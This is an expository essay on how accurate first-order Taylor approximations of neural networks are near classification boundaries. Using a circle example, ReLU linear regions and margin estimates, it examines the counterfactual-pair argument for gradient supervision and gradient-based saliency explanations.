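# When first-order Taylor approximations of deep networks are reasonable near classification boundaries

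## Gradients, Taylor approximations and classification boundaries

A deep neural network is a composition of many layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear operation. The resulting function is highly non-linear, but researchers often treat it as linear over short distances. At a given input, they compute how fast the output changes with each coordinate, and they assume that the same rates hold at nearby inputs. They use this first-order Taylor approximation to explain predictions, build inputs that fool a network, estimate how large a disturbance a network can tolerate, and design training methods.

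How good a first-order Taylor approximation is depends on the network, the distance from the point of expansion, and what we want to learn from it. Errors matter most near a classification boundary, where a small change in input can switch the predicted class. One argument for linearisation uses counterfactual pairs, which are two minimally different examples with different correct labels. The argument relies on the two examples being close together.

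### Scores, boundaries and margins

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and picks one of several classes. A network does this by computing a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicting the class with the highest logit. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference z between the two logits. The network predicts the first class if z is positive and the second if z is negative. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a probability for the first class. It equals 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.88 at z = 2 and about 0.12 at z = −2.

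*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs at which their scores tie, which in the two-class case is where z(x) = 0. This is the model's boundary, which differs from the true boundary, where the correct label changes, wherever the network makes mistakes. The true boundary always lies between two images with different correct labels, but both images may be on the same side of the model's boundary.

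The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point on the model's boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that makes two class scores tie. Some papers also use "margin" for the gap between the two scores. Elsayed and colleagues stress that these quantities are very different, since the score gap is easy to read off the output but the exact distance in input space is intractable to compute for a deep network.

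A function of two variables is enough to show most of what follows. Let

z(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² − 1.

Its boundary is the circle of radius 1 around the origin, with z negative inside and positive outside. At the point (0.9, 0) the logit is −0.19 and the margin is 0.1. At (0.5, 0) the logit is −0.75 and the margin is 0.5.

### The linear approximation and its error

The input gradient ∇z(x) is the vector of rates at which z changes as each input coordinate changes, with the network's weights held fixed. For a step δ away from x, the first-order approximation is

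z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + ∇z(x)·δ.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a first-order Taylor approximation geometrically as replacing the function by its tangent plane at x. The approximation is useful in practice because one gradient computation gives an estimate for every nearby input, without running the network again.

Neural tangent kernel theory linearises a network in its weights, around their initial values, rather than in its input. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* (2022) shows that the second derivatives with respect to the weights shrink as such networks grow wider. The accuracy of this approximation does not determine whether the output is close to linear in the input.

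The difference between the true output and the estimate is the remainder, R. Its leading part comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of z, which measures how fast the gradient itself changes and so how curved the function is. To bound R one needs a limit on that curvature. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, call a function L-smooth if its gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. For a twice-differentiable function this implies that no eigenvalue of the Hessian is larger than L in absolute value. The remainder then satisfies

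|R| ≤ ½·L·‖δ‖².

*Convex Optimization* (2014) proves this in a few lines. At a fraction t of the way along the straight line from x to x + δ, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most L·t·‖δ‖, so using the gradient at x to estimate the slope along the path gives an error of at most L·t·‖δ‖². Averaging this bound over t from 0 to 1 gives the factor of one half. The proof does not require the function to be convex.

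In the circle example, the gradient is (2x₁, 2x₂) and the Hessian is twice the identity matrix everywhere, so L = 2 and the bound is ‖δ‖². The remainder equals this bound. Going from (0.9, 0) to (1.1, 0), the logit rises from −0.19 to 0.21, a change of 0.40. The gradient at the start is (1.8, 0) and the step is 0.2 long, so the estimate is 0.36, which is too low by 0.04, or 0.2 squared. Going from (0.5, 0) to (1.5, 0), the logit rises by 2.0 and the estimate is 1.0. This step is five times as long, and the error grows from 10% to 50% of the true change.

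That proportionality is the usual case. The predicted change is ‖∇z(x)‖·‖δ‖·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the step. It shrinks in proportion to the step, while the remainder shrinks with the square of the step, so dividing one by the other gives

|R| / |predicted change| ≤ ½ · (L / ‖∇z(x)‖) · ‖δ‖ / |cos θ|.

The relevant quantity is curvature relative to the size of the gradient. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) defines "normalised curvature" as the norm of the Hessian divided by the norm of the gradient. The paper divides by the gradient norm because multiplying a function by ten multiplies its Hessian by ten without making the function any less linear. A network with small gradients can therefore have a small Hessian and still be strongly curved relative to those gradients.

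The rule fails when cos θ or the gradient is zero. A step of 0.2 from (0.9, 0) at right angles to the gradient leads to (0.9, 0.2). The estimated change is zero, but the true change is 0.04. Halving the step does not help, since the estimate still misses the entire change. A longer sideways step, to (0.9, 0.5), crosses the circle, and z rises to 0.06 while the estimate stays at −0.19. Any first-order method therefore has difficulty with pairs of inputs that differ in a direction where the network's output has zero local slope.

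The bound doesn't include distance from the boundary either, and a shorter step tightens it anywhere. From (3, 0) to (3.2, 0), the true change is 1.24 and the estimate is 1.20, an error of about 3%. This step is as long as the one from (0.9, 0) to (1.1, 0) but starts twenty times as far from the circle. Its relative error is smaller because the gradient is larger there. In a trained network, the curvature may be systematically higher or lower near the boundary than elsewhere, which only measurement can settle.

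### Estimating the margin

The same approximation gives an estimate of the margin. Replace z by its tangent plane and look for the shortest step that brings the plane to zero. The step runs along the gradient, the direction in which the plane changes fastest, and its length is

|z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖.

Elsayed and colleagues derive the multiclass version, which replaces z with the gap between two scores and ∇z with the difference between their gradients. They also allow other distance measures. For instance, if the size of a step is the largest change to any single coordinate, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

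At (0.9, 0) the estimate is 0.19/1.8, or 0.106, against a true margin of 0.1. At (0.5, 0) it is 0.75/1, or 0.75, against a true margin of 0.5. Both estimates are too high because the slope steepens toward the circle, so the boundary is closer than the tangent plane predicts. Outside the circle, the estimate is too low. At (1.5, 0) it is 0.42, and the true margin is again 0.5. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports errors in both directions for real networks too.

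*Neural Expansion* (2026) keeps the remainder in the calculation and so gets an exact expression. With a single logit, the distance t from x to the boundary along a direction d of unit length is

t = −(z(x) + R) / (∇z(x)·d),

where R is the remainder at the crossing point and the denominator must not be zero. On the circle R equals t². From (0.9, 0) the numerator is 0.19 − 0.01 = 0.18, and dividing by 1.8 gives the true 0.1. From (0.5, 0) it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, which gives the true 0.5. This is no recipe for computing margins, because finding R requires the crossing point, but it locates the error of the linear estimate in the size of R compared with z. Close to the boundary z normally falls in proportion to the distance and R with its square, so the estimate improves. Being near the boundary does help in this case, for the simple reason that the length of the step is the distance to the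 boundary.

### Networks that are exactly linear in pieces

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, t) for an input t. Its graph has a kink at zero, and Srinivas and colleagues note that the second derivative does not exist there. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at such kinks however short the step across them, so in general no finite L works and the bound above does not apply as it stands.

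Away from the kinks, the first-order approximation is much more accurate than the bound suggests. At any given input, each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, putting out zero. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, point out that as long as this on/off pattern is fixed, each layer of units acts as a fixed diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. The whole network then reduces to a product of matrices plus a constant, and the first-order approximation is exact. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes these regions as convex polytopes, flat-sided cells that fill the input space, and the network applies a single linear map (plus a constant) within each.

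The linear regions are tiny, though. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and measured the distance from 10,000 sample points to the nearest edge of a linear region. Throughout training, the average distance was roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons, or about 0.002 to 0.008 for a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. By comparison, changing one pixel from black to white, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the input a distance of 1. Hanin and Rolnick also counted the regions along straight lines through the input space. The count was about equal to the number of neurons before training and within a small factor of it afterwards. They observe that two inputs closer together than the typical distance to an edge probably share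 a region and are unlikely to get different labels. This implies that two images the network labels differently will usually lie in different regions, often with many edges between them.

Exactness inside one region is therefore of little use at realistic distances. The approximation has to hold across many regions, and it does if the gradient changes little from the starting region to the others on the path. In the circle example, a small ReLU network can replace each square, over any bounded range, with a chain of straight segments 0.01 wide that touch the parabola at their ends. Between x₁ = 0.9 and x₁ = 1.1 there are 20 segments, and the slope rises from 1.81 in the first to 2.19 in the last. Extending the first slope over the whole distance predicts a change of 0.362, while the true change is 0.40. The linear estimate is exact within the first segment, but across all 20 it is only about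 as accurate as it was for the smooth function.

First-order approximations can fail badly for some networks. Hanin and Rolnick describe a known construction in which a network with 3n + 4 neurons computes a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. With n = 10, 34 neurons produce 1,024 teeth, and the slope on one side of a tooth doesn't help predict the output a few teeth away. They also show that a little random noise in the weights destroys most of the teeth, which is some reason to think that ordinary training does not produce such functions.

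In ReLU networks, jumps in the gradient play the role that second derivatives play in smooth networks. *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) proposes using the difference between the gradients of two adjacent regions in place of the second derivative. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound that needs no second derivatives. For a step along the gradient, the error as a fraction of the predicted change is at most the largest relative change in the gradient within one step length of the starting point. Under this bound, even a hundred jumps do no harm if they nearly cancel, but a single large jump can make the estimate badly wrong.

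Bubeck and colleagues then prove that the gradient is stable in wide two-layer networks with random weights. Their inputs have length √d, where d is the number of coordinates, and both the output and the gradient are of order 1. A ReLU network's gradient changes abruptly at the smallest distances, and the function may be very complicated at distances comparable to √d. The gradient stays nearly constant over a broad range of distances in between, including steps of length about 1, which are enough to change the sign of the output. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the result to more layers, but requires even the narrowest layer to be wider than a logarithmic term raised to a power of 240 times the number of layers, which no practical network approaches. The theorems show that a network can have thousands of kinks and still be nearly linear over useful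 distances, but they cover only untrained networks. Whether training preserves this near-linearity is an empirical question. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* offers one hint. It found that a network's regions can be merged into clusters while keeping its accuracy, so many regions must compute similar functions.

### Four claims about local linearity

People who call a network "locally linear" near a boundary may mean that the first-order approximation predicts the output values well, that it gives the correct sign of the change, that the gradient points to the nearest boundary point, or that the boundary is flat. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

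The remainder R is the error in the estimated change, so predicting values well requires R to be small compared with the true change. Getting the sign right is a much weaker requirement. From (0.5, 0) to (1.5, 0), the estimate is only half the true change but has the right sign, and an error of that size may not matter to someone who only wants to know which pixels increase the score. The sign can be wrong when the gradient reverses along the path. From (−0.1, 0) to (1.1, 0), the estimate is −0.24 and the true change is +1.20. A correct sign also doesn't guarantee the correct class. From (0.5, 0) to (1.2, 0), the estimate correctly has z increasing, but only to −0.05, which is still inside the circle, while the true value is 0.44, which is outside.

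The gradient can point to the nearest boundary point even where the first-order estimate of the distance is poor. On the circle it does so from everywhere except the centre, including places where the estimate is 50% too high. On an ellipse, with z = x₁² + 4x₂² − 1, the gradient can miss the nearest boundary point. From (0.5, 0) it points along the horizontal axis to a boundary point 0.5 away, but the nearest boundary points, at about (0.67, ±0.37), are 0.41 away and about 66 degrees off that direction. From (0.9, 0), however, it points to the nearest boundary point.

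Flatness concerns the shape of the set where z = 0. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) traces the hypothesis that a deep network's boundary locally resembles that of a linear classifier to early research on adversarial examples, inputs changed very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. A boundary can be flat while the output is strongly curved. Without x₂, the example becomes z = x₁² − 1, and the boundary near (1, 0) is a straight line, but the linear estimate of the change in z from (0.5, 0) to (1.5, 0) is still 1.0, while the true change is 2.0. A boundary can also be curved while the output is linear along every ray from the centre, as with z = √(x₁² + x₂²) − 1. Its boundary is the same circle as before, and the linear estimate of the margin is exact everywhere except at the centre.

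## The argument from counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two similar inputs with different labels, such as a film review and the same review edited from praise to criticism, or a photograph of a surfboard on a beach and the same photograph with the surfboard erased. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) uses such pairs to train networks. Ordinary training fits the output at each example but doesn't constrain it between examples, so many different boundaries fit the same data. The difference between the two members of a pair shows which change in the input should change the label, and gradient supervision pushes the input gradient towards the direction of that difference.

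The method uses the gradient at one example to influence the output at another, which makes sense only if the first-order approximation is good enough across the gap. Teney and colleagues call the approximation reasonable here because the two examples "lie close to one another and to the classification boundary, by definition". Spelled out, the argument is:

1. First-order approximations of deep networks have already been useful for explaining predictions and generating adversarial examples.
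2. The two members of a counterfactual pair are close to one another.
3. They are also close to the classification boundary.
4. The higher-order terms in the Taylor expansion from one member to the other are therefore negligible.
5. To give the two members different outputs, the gradient should therefore align with the vector that joins them.

Two explanation methods, LIME and Grad-CAM, and a 2014 paper on adversarial examples by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy are the precedents for this argument, but they give it only limited support. An attacker uses the gradient to choose a direction that suits the approximation, while someone rewriting a review chooses one without looking at any gradient.

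### The expansion and the loss

Call the two members xᵢ and xⱼ. The paper prints the Taylor expansion as

f(xⱼ) = f(xᵢ) + f′(xᵢ)(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ½ f″(xᵢ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + …

The linear term has the wrong sign, since the step from xᵢ to xⱼ is xⱼ − xᵢ. In the circle example, the printed version predicts that the logit falls by 0.36 between (0.9, 0) and (1.1, 0), when it actually rises. The quadratic term is unaffected because squaring removes the sign. The loss function uses the correct difference:

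L_GS = 1 − (gᵢ · ĝᵢ) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖ĝᵢ‖), with gᵢ = ∇f(xᵢ) and ĝᵢ = xⱼ − xᵢ.

This loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the difference vector. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Training minimises the classification loss plus λ times this loss, with the weight λ chosen on validation data. Each training step needs two extra backward passes, because changing a gradient by gradient descent requires second derivatives.

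With a single output that is high for the positive class, the gradient should point from the negative member to the positive one, whichever of them is xᵢ. Applying the printed formula at both members would set opposite targets. For a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere, the two losses would always add up to 2, so training could not reduce their sum. A working implementation therefore has to use the labels to set the direction of the difference vector.

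The paper argues that the terms beyond the first order "virtually vanish" because (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵐ approaches 0 for m > 1. But the linear term also shrinks as xᵢ − xⱼ approaches 0, so the remainder must be judged relative to the predicted change. The earlier bound on this ratio depends on the length and direction of the step δ between the members and on the network's curvature relative to its gradient, but not on distance from the boundary. The claim that higher-order terms vanish therefore depends only on how close the members are to each other.

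### Closeness in meaning and closeness in vectors

Teney and colleagues define the members of a pair as differing by a minimal change "in a semantic sense". People judge this by reading the two texts or looking at the two images. But a footnote defines the inputs as vectors produced by a pretrained image network or text encoder. Taylor's theorem requires the two vectors to be close, and semantic closeness doesn't guarantee that.

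*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) also gives no number to use in a bound on the remainder. It defines a local boundary as all the inputs within some distance ε of an example, together with their labels. In practice, it sets no formula for that distance and relies on experts to write inputs that are similar to the example but meaningfully different. This is a sensible way to test whether a model understands a task.

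For short edits to text, the vectors tend to be close. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared sentences with their negations using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the vectors that text encoders assign to them. A sentence was closer to its negation than to a nearly unrelated sentence in 99.27% of cases. In one example, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" was closer to its negation than to a paraphrase under eight of nine encoders, and equally close to both under the ninth. Across the dataset, though, a sentence was closer to one that people rated as nearly equivalent than to its negation in 77.25% of cases.

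The closeness comes mostly from shared wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found that the embeddings of "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. Restating an instruction faithfully in new words moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversing it with a small edit. When Frias matched the amount of shared wording, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons. The test sets were small, with 80 pairs in all, but the result fits Cao's. A small change in meaning may not produce a nearby vector if it is expressed in new words.

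Two vectors with a cosine near 1 are also farther apart than they sound. If both have length 1, the distance between them is √(2 − 2·cos), so a similarity of 0.9608 corresponds to a distance of 0.28. Cao reports that most encoders give nearly unrelated sentences similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, or distances between 1.26 and 0.63. If the encoders are comparable, the one-word reversal is therefore between a quarter and a half as far away as an unrelated sentence. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an average BERTScore, a similarity built from the cosines of word vectors, of 0.969 between film reviews and their human edits, but even a set of machine-written counterfactuals that often replace the whole review scores 0.914.

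Teney and colleagues never measure the distance between the members of their pairs, which probably varies a lot between their experiments. For visual question answering, where a network answers questions about an image, they start from 36 feature vectors per image and mask those that overlap with the regions people looked at. If masking sets these vectors to zero, the two members differ by the full masked vectors. This change is minimal in that it removes only the relevant evidence, but it is not a small step.

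The paper's sentiment classifier trims each review to 32 tokens (words or punctuation marks), represents each token as a vector of 50 numbers, averages the vectors and applies a linear classifier followed by a sigmoid. Its logit is exactly linear in the average, so a first-order approximation of the logit is exact at any distance. Replacing one word in 32 moves the average by only 1/32 of the distance between the two word vectors, but this closeness makes no difference to the model. Its gradient points in the same direction everywhere, and the cosine loss depends only on direction. Any gain from gradient supervision on this task is therefore no evidence that counterfactual pairs are close enough for a first-order approximation. The paper's classifiers for images and for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) contain ReLU layers, so the distance between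 paired examples could matter there.

### Closeness relative to the scale of the function

Even a measured gap can be called small only in comparison with the distance over which the gradient changes appreciably, because the gap's size depends on how the inputs are scaled. Multiplying every input by 1,000 and dividing the first layer's weights by 1,000 leaves the network's outputs unchanged but makes every gap 1,000 times as large.

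If a classifier outputs the probability p = σ(w·x) and the two inputs in a pair have logits w·x of −4 and +4, the probability rises from 0.018 to 0.982, a change of 0.96. The slope of the sigmoid at −4 is 0.0177, and the logit changes by 8, so the gradient at the first input predicts a change of 0.14.

Moving the two members closer together doesn't make the linear approximation more accurate if their logits stay at −4 and +4. If they are a distance h apart along w, keeping those logits requires w to have length 8/h. The gradient then grows as 1/h while the gap shrinks as h, so the linear estimate remains 0.14 however small h is. The second derivative grows as 1/h², so the quadratic term remains 0.54, almost four times the linear one. Adding more terms doesn't help either, because the Taylor series of the sigmoid around −4 converges only within about 5.1 of that point, and +4 is 8 away.

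In this example the logit is exactly linear, so expanding the logit instead of the probability would remove the error (a later section compares the two choices). But expanding a logit can produce the same kind of error. If we shrink the circle from radius 1 to radius s by replacing z(x) with z(x/s), the pair (0.5s, 0) and (1.5s, 0) is a distance s apart. The true change in the logit is 2.0 and the linear estimate is 1.0 for every value of s.

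Neither example contradicts Taylor's theorem. For a fixed smooth function whose gradient is not at right angles to the step, the relative error goes to zero as the pair gets closer. But the examples use a different function for each gap, and training also fits the function to the gaps in the dataset, because the classification loss pushes the outputs of each pair apart however narrow the gap is. If the logit has to change by 8 over a distance of 0.01, its slope must be at least 800 somewhere in between. The definition of a counterfactual pair allows this change to be spread evenly over the gap, which makes the linear estimate excellent, or concentrated in a small part of it, which makes the gradient at either end a poor guide to the total change.

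### The true boundary and the model's boundary

The phrase "by definition" is more accurate for the true boundary, which lies between the two members of a pair. Each member is therefore no further from the boundary than from the other member. Even this claim is less exact for text, because most points between two text encodings do not correspond to any text and so have no correct label.

The Taylor expansion, however, describes the current network, whose boundary may differ from the true one. Gardner and colleagues state that they mean the true boundary, not a model's. They describe adversarial examples, which change the network's prediction but not the correct label, as almost the opposite of their contrast sets. A counterfactual edit changes the correct label, and the network may still make the same prediction.

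Teney and colleagues' results show that this happens often. Their sentiment model, trained without edited reviews, classified 82.6% of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.3% of the edited ones. The two reviews in a pair have opposite correct labels, so the model gives them the same label exactly when it gets one right and the other wrong. Only such pairs can make the two accuracies differ, so the model must have given both reviews the same label in at least 82.6 − 55.3 = 27.3% of pairs.

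This calculation requires the two test sets to match one to one, and they do. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers revise IMDb film reviews and kept one revision for each original, with 488 originals in the test set. Bae and colleagues count 245 positive and 243 negative reviews among the originals, and 243 positive and 245 negative among the edits, as expected if every edit flips the label. Teney and colleagues used the paired version of this data. In at least 133 of the 488 pairs, both reviews were on the same side of the model's boundary.

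There is also an upper limit. Every pair with exactly one mistake uses up one of the errors, so their share cannot exceed the two error rates added together, here 17.4 + 44.7 = 62.1%. The same arithmetic works for other models on these test sets:

| Model | Training reviews | Correct on originals | Correct on edits | Pairs given one label twice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | originals | 82.6% | 55.3% | 27.3–62.1% | Teney and colleagues |
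| Averaged word vectors | originals and edits | 82.0% | 88.7% | 6.7–29.3% | Teney and colleagues |
| Bi-LSTM | 1,707 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% | 23.6–65.0% | Kaushik and colleagues |
| BERT | 1,707 originals | 87.4% | 82.2% | 5.2–30.4% | Kaushik and colleagues |
| BERT | 19,000 originals | 93.2% | 88.3% | 4.9–18.5% | Kaushik and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-large | 1,707 originals | 94.1% | 92.3% | 1.9–13.6% | Bae and colleagues |

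Trimming reviews to 32 tokens could explain part of the first figure, because the model would receive identical inputs for any pair that differed only after that point. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since the Bi-LSTM, a recurrent network, received up to 300 tokens and still assigned the same label to both reviews in at least 23.6% of pairs.

Larger pretrained models separate most of the pairs. RoBERTa-large puts the two reviews on opposite sides of its boundary in at least 86% of pairs, without having seen an edited review in training. Gardner and colleagues measured this more directly with their own expert edits of 488 IMDb reviews. BERT classified both members correctly in 77.8% of pairs, so it gave them the same label in at most 22.2%. A strong model won't necessarily separate the pairs on other tasks. Bae and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large's accuracy at detecting sexism fell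 from 92.7% on original statements to 49.2% on edited ones. Those test sets don't match one to one, so these accuracies can't bound the share of pairs separated, but the large drop suggests that many edits did not cross the model's boundary.

If the network separates a pair, its boundary crosses the line between the members, so the nearer member is within half the gap of the boundary. If the network does not separate the pair, the boundary could be any distance away. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this depends on the model. They put linear classifiers on top of pretrained encoders and searched within a fixed radius of each embedding for a point with a different predicted class. On IMDb, BERT and RoBERTa encoders had the same accuracy to two decimal places, but the search succeeded 19 percentage points more often with one than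 with the other. Some of that difference may only reflect the scales of the two embedding spaces, since the search radius was the same in both. But outcomes also changed when they replaced only the linear classifier, with accuracy almost unchanged.

Gradient supervision trains on both members of each pair, which weakens this objection. Once the network has learned both labels, the two members lie on opposite sides of its boundary. The claim is therefore reasonable for training pairs late in training, doubtful at the start, and an open question for new pairs. The loss uses the gradient at the training examples, which may be some distance from the boundary, although Teney and colleagues describe the objective in the abstract of the published version as orienting the gradient "on a model's decision boundary". A later section discusses whether networks are less curved near their own boundaries.

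### From a small remainder to an aligned gradient

If the higher-order terms are negligible, the change in output is ‖g‖·‖δ‖·cos θ. For a gradient of fixed length, this is largest when θ is zero, which is the paper's reason for aligning the gradient with the difference vector. But the change only has to be large enough to produce a different label, and a longer gradient can achieve that at any angle below 90 degrees, so alignment isn't necessary.

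Even a perfect classifier can have a substantial gradient supervision loss. Suppose the circle is the true boundary and the network computes z exactly. The points (0.9, 0) and (1.1, 0.3) form a pair on opposite sides of the circle. The gradient at the first point is directed straight outwards, 56 degrees away from the difference vector, so the loss is 0.45. Reducing this loss would tilt the gradient away from its correct direction.

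The loss would be harmless here if the edit took the shortest route across the boundary, because that route and the gradient at the crossing point both meet a smooth boundary at right angles. "Minimal change" would therefore justify alignment if it meant minimal in vector distance. Human editors minimise something other than vector distance, and they often disagree. Kaushik and colleagues asked two workers to revise each review to fit the new label, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The positions the two workers changed overlapped by 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% for the longest reviews. Each version gives a different difference vector, and one gradient cannot align with all of them. If two difference vectors are at right angles, the best compromise is 45 degrees from both and leaves a loss of 0.29 for each.

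Counterfactual pairs can also teach a classifier to neglect features the editor didn't change. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers a sigmoid classifier whose input has an edited part and an unedited part. The unedited part is the same in both members of a pair, so the classifier can separate them using the edited part alone, and training with the ordinary classification loss tends to neglect the rest. Gradient supervision encourages this more explicitly, because the difference vector is zero in every unedited coordinate and the loss reaches zero only if the gradient is zero there too.

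This can do harm when the unedited part also matters. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example from natural language inference. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in a sentence about two children flips its label, but changing "two" to "three" would flip it too. A model that learns only from the first edit may learn to ignore numbers. Joshi and He prove a version of this for a linear model with normally distributed features. If the edited features carry less than about 77% of the reliable signal (measured by the squared length of their mean), training with the edits gives a larger error under changed conditions than training without them. In their experiments, RoBERTa models trained on pairs that differ by inserted words scored 55.0% on edits involving negation, while models trained on the same number of ordinary examples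 scored 69.3%. None of these models used gradient supervision, so the results concern the information in the pairs and not the loss, but they suggest that the difference vector is at best a partial target for the gradient.

### What the second example adds

Having two examples instead of one allows a better approximation than the one in the paper. Let m be the midpoint between xᵢ and xⱼ, and expand z around m instead of around one end. The two members are at m + δ/2 and m − δ/2. The quadratic term is the same for both, because squaring removes the sign, and it cancels when one subtracts one output from the other:

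z(xⱼ) − z(xᵢ) = ∇z(m)·δ + (1/24)·T + …

Here T is the third derivative of z along the step, multiplied by the cube of the step's length. Averaging the gradients at the two ends also cancels the quadratic term:

z(xⱼ) − z(xᵢ) = ½(∇z(xᵢ) + ∇z(xⱼ))·δ − (1/12)·T + …

The leading error from averaging the two end gradients is twice as large as the error from using the midpoint gradient, and has the opposite sign. Both errors shrink with the cube of the gap, while the error from using a single end gradient shrinks with its square. The table below compares the three estimates on the circle and on the sigmoid.

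| Step | True change | Gradient at the start | Gradient at the midpoint | Average of the end gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, (0.5, 0) to (1.5, 0) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Circle, (−0.1, 0) to (1.1, 0) | 1.20 | −0.24 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Circle, (0.9, 0) to (0.9, 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sigmoid, logit −1 to +1 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Sigmoid, logit −4 to +4 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 2.00 | 0.14 |

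On the circle both rules are exact, because z is quadratic and its third derivative is zero. They correct both the estimate that had the wrong sign and the starting gradient's prediction of no change for the sideways step. They are much less accurate on the sigmoid. Between logits of −4 and +4, the midpoint gradient predicts a change in probability of 2.00, which is impossible. Averaging the gradients at the two ends is no better than using one end, since the curve is equally flat at both. Cancelling the quadratic term helps only if the cubic term is small, which again depends on the size of the gap relative to the scale of the function.

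The guarantee is also weaker if we know only that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Estimates from the midpoint gradient or the average of the two end gradients then have an error of at most ¼·L·‖δ‖², half the bound for the gradient at one end. ReLU networks have no finite L across their kinks, but if the slope along the path jumps only once, the bound is still halved. An estimate from the starting gradient can be off by as much as the jump times the step length, and the midpoint and average estimates by at most half that.

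For text, averaging the gradients at the two ends is more practical than using the gradient at the midpoint, because the midpoint between two encodings usually doesn't correspond to an actual sentence and the network may never have received anything like it. Gradient supervision can also use both ends, since aligning only one gradient still allows the other to point the opposite way. If both gradients point along the step from the negative member to the positive one, their average predicts a rise in the output, and only the cubic and higher terms can make this prediction wrong.

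Running the network on both members of the pair gives the true change in output, so neither rule is needed to find its size. The gradient is useful for dividing that change among the input coordinates, because its dot product with δ is a sum with one term per coordinate.

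## Explaining a prediction with a linear approximation

Many explanation methods divide a model's output among the input coordinates, giving each pixel or word a number for its importance to the prediction. Researchers usually show these numbers as a heatmap. In a linear model, the weights supply such numbers directly. For a deep network, the methods build a linear model that matches the network around one input. They differ in how they build the linear model and how far from that input they use it.

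Teney and colleagues cite the explanation methods LIME and Grad-CAM, which are odd precedents for a Taylor expansion in the input. LIME computes no gradient, and Grad-CAM takes its gradient with respect to the activations of a late layer. Teney and colleagues do not cite two more directly relevant methods, the 2013 saliency map and integrated gradients.

### Saliency maps and gradient times input

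Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the score of a class near an image I₀ as

S(I) ≈ w·I + b,

where w is the gradient of the raw class score at I₀. The importance of a pixel is the absolute value of its entry in w, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image is in colour. One backward pass through the network gives the whole saliency map. A large value marks a pixel that needs to change only a little to change the score a lot, and Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object.

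*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* used gradient maps and colour-based segmentation to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 image recognition contest. The network was not trained on boxes. All five of its guesses were wrong for 46.4% of images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which did train on them. The gradient therefore contains coarse information about where the object is.

A saliency map ranks pixels by the slope at I₀. It predicts no output at any other point, so the remainder does not affect it. Problems arise when a reader takes the map to measure how much each pixel contributed to the score. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes this kind of map as a Taylor expansion around a point infinitesimally far from I₀. Nearly all of the score is then in the constant term, which the map does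 not distribute among the pixels.

Gradient times input is meant to distribute the score across the input, and it multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding input value. Later papers often credit it to Simonyan and colleagues, although their map uses the gradient alone. The products add up to ∇f(x)·x, the first-order estimate of f(x) − f(0). This estimate extrapolates from the image all the way to an input of zeros, which is often a black image. In the circle example, the products at (0.9, 0) add up to 1.62, but the logit there is only 0.81 higher than at the origin.

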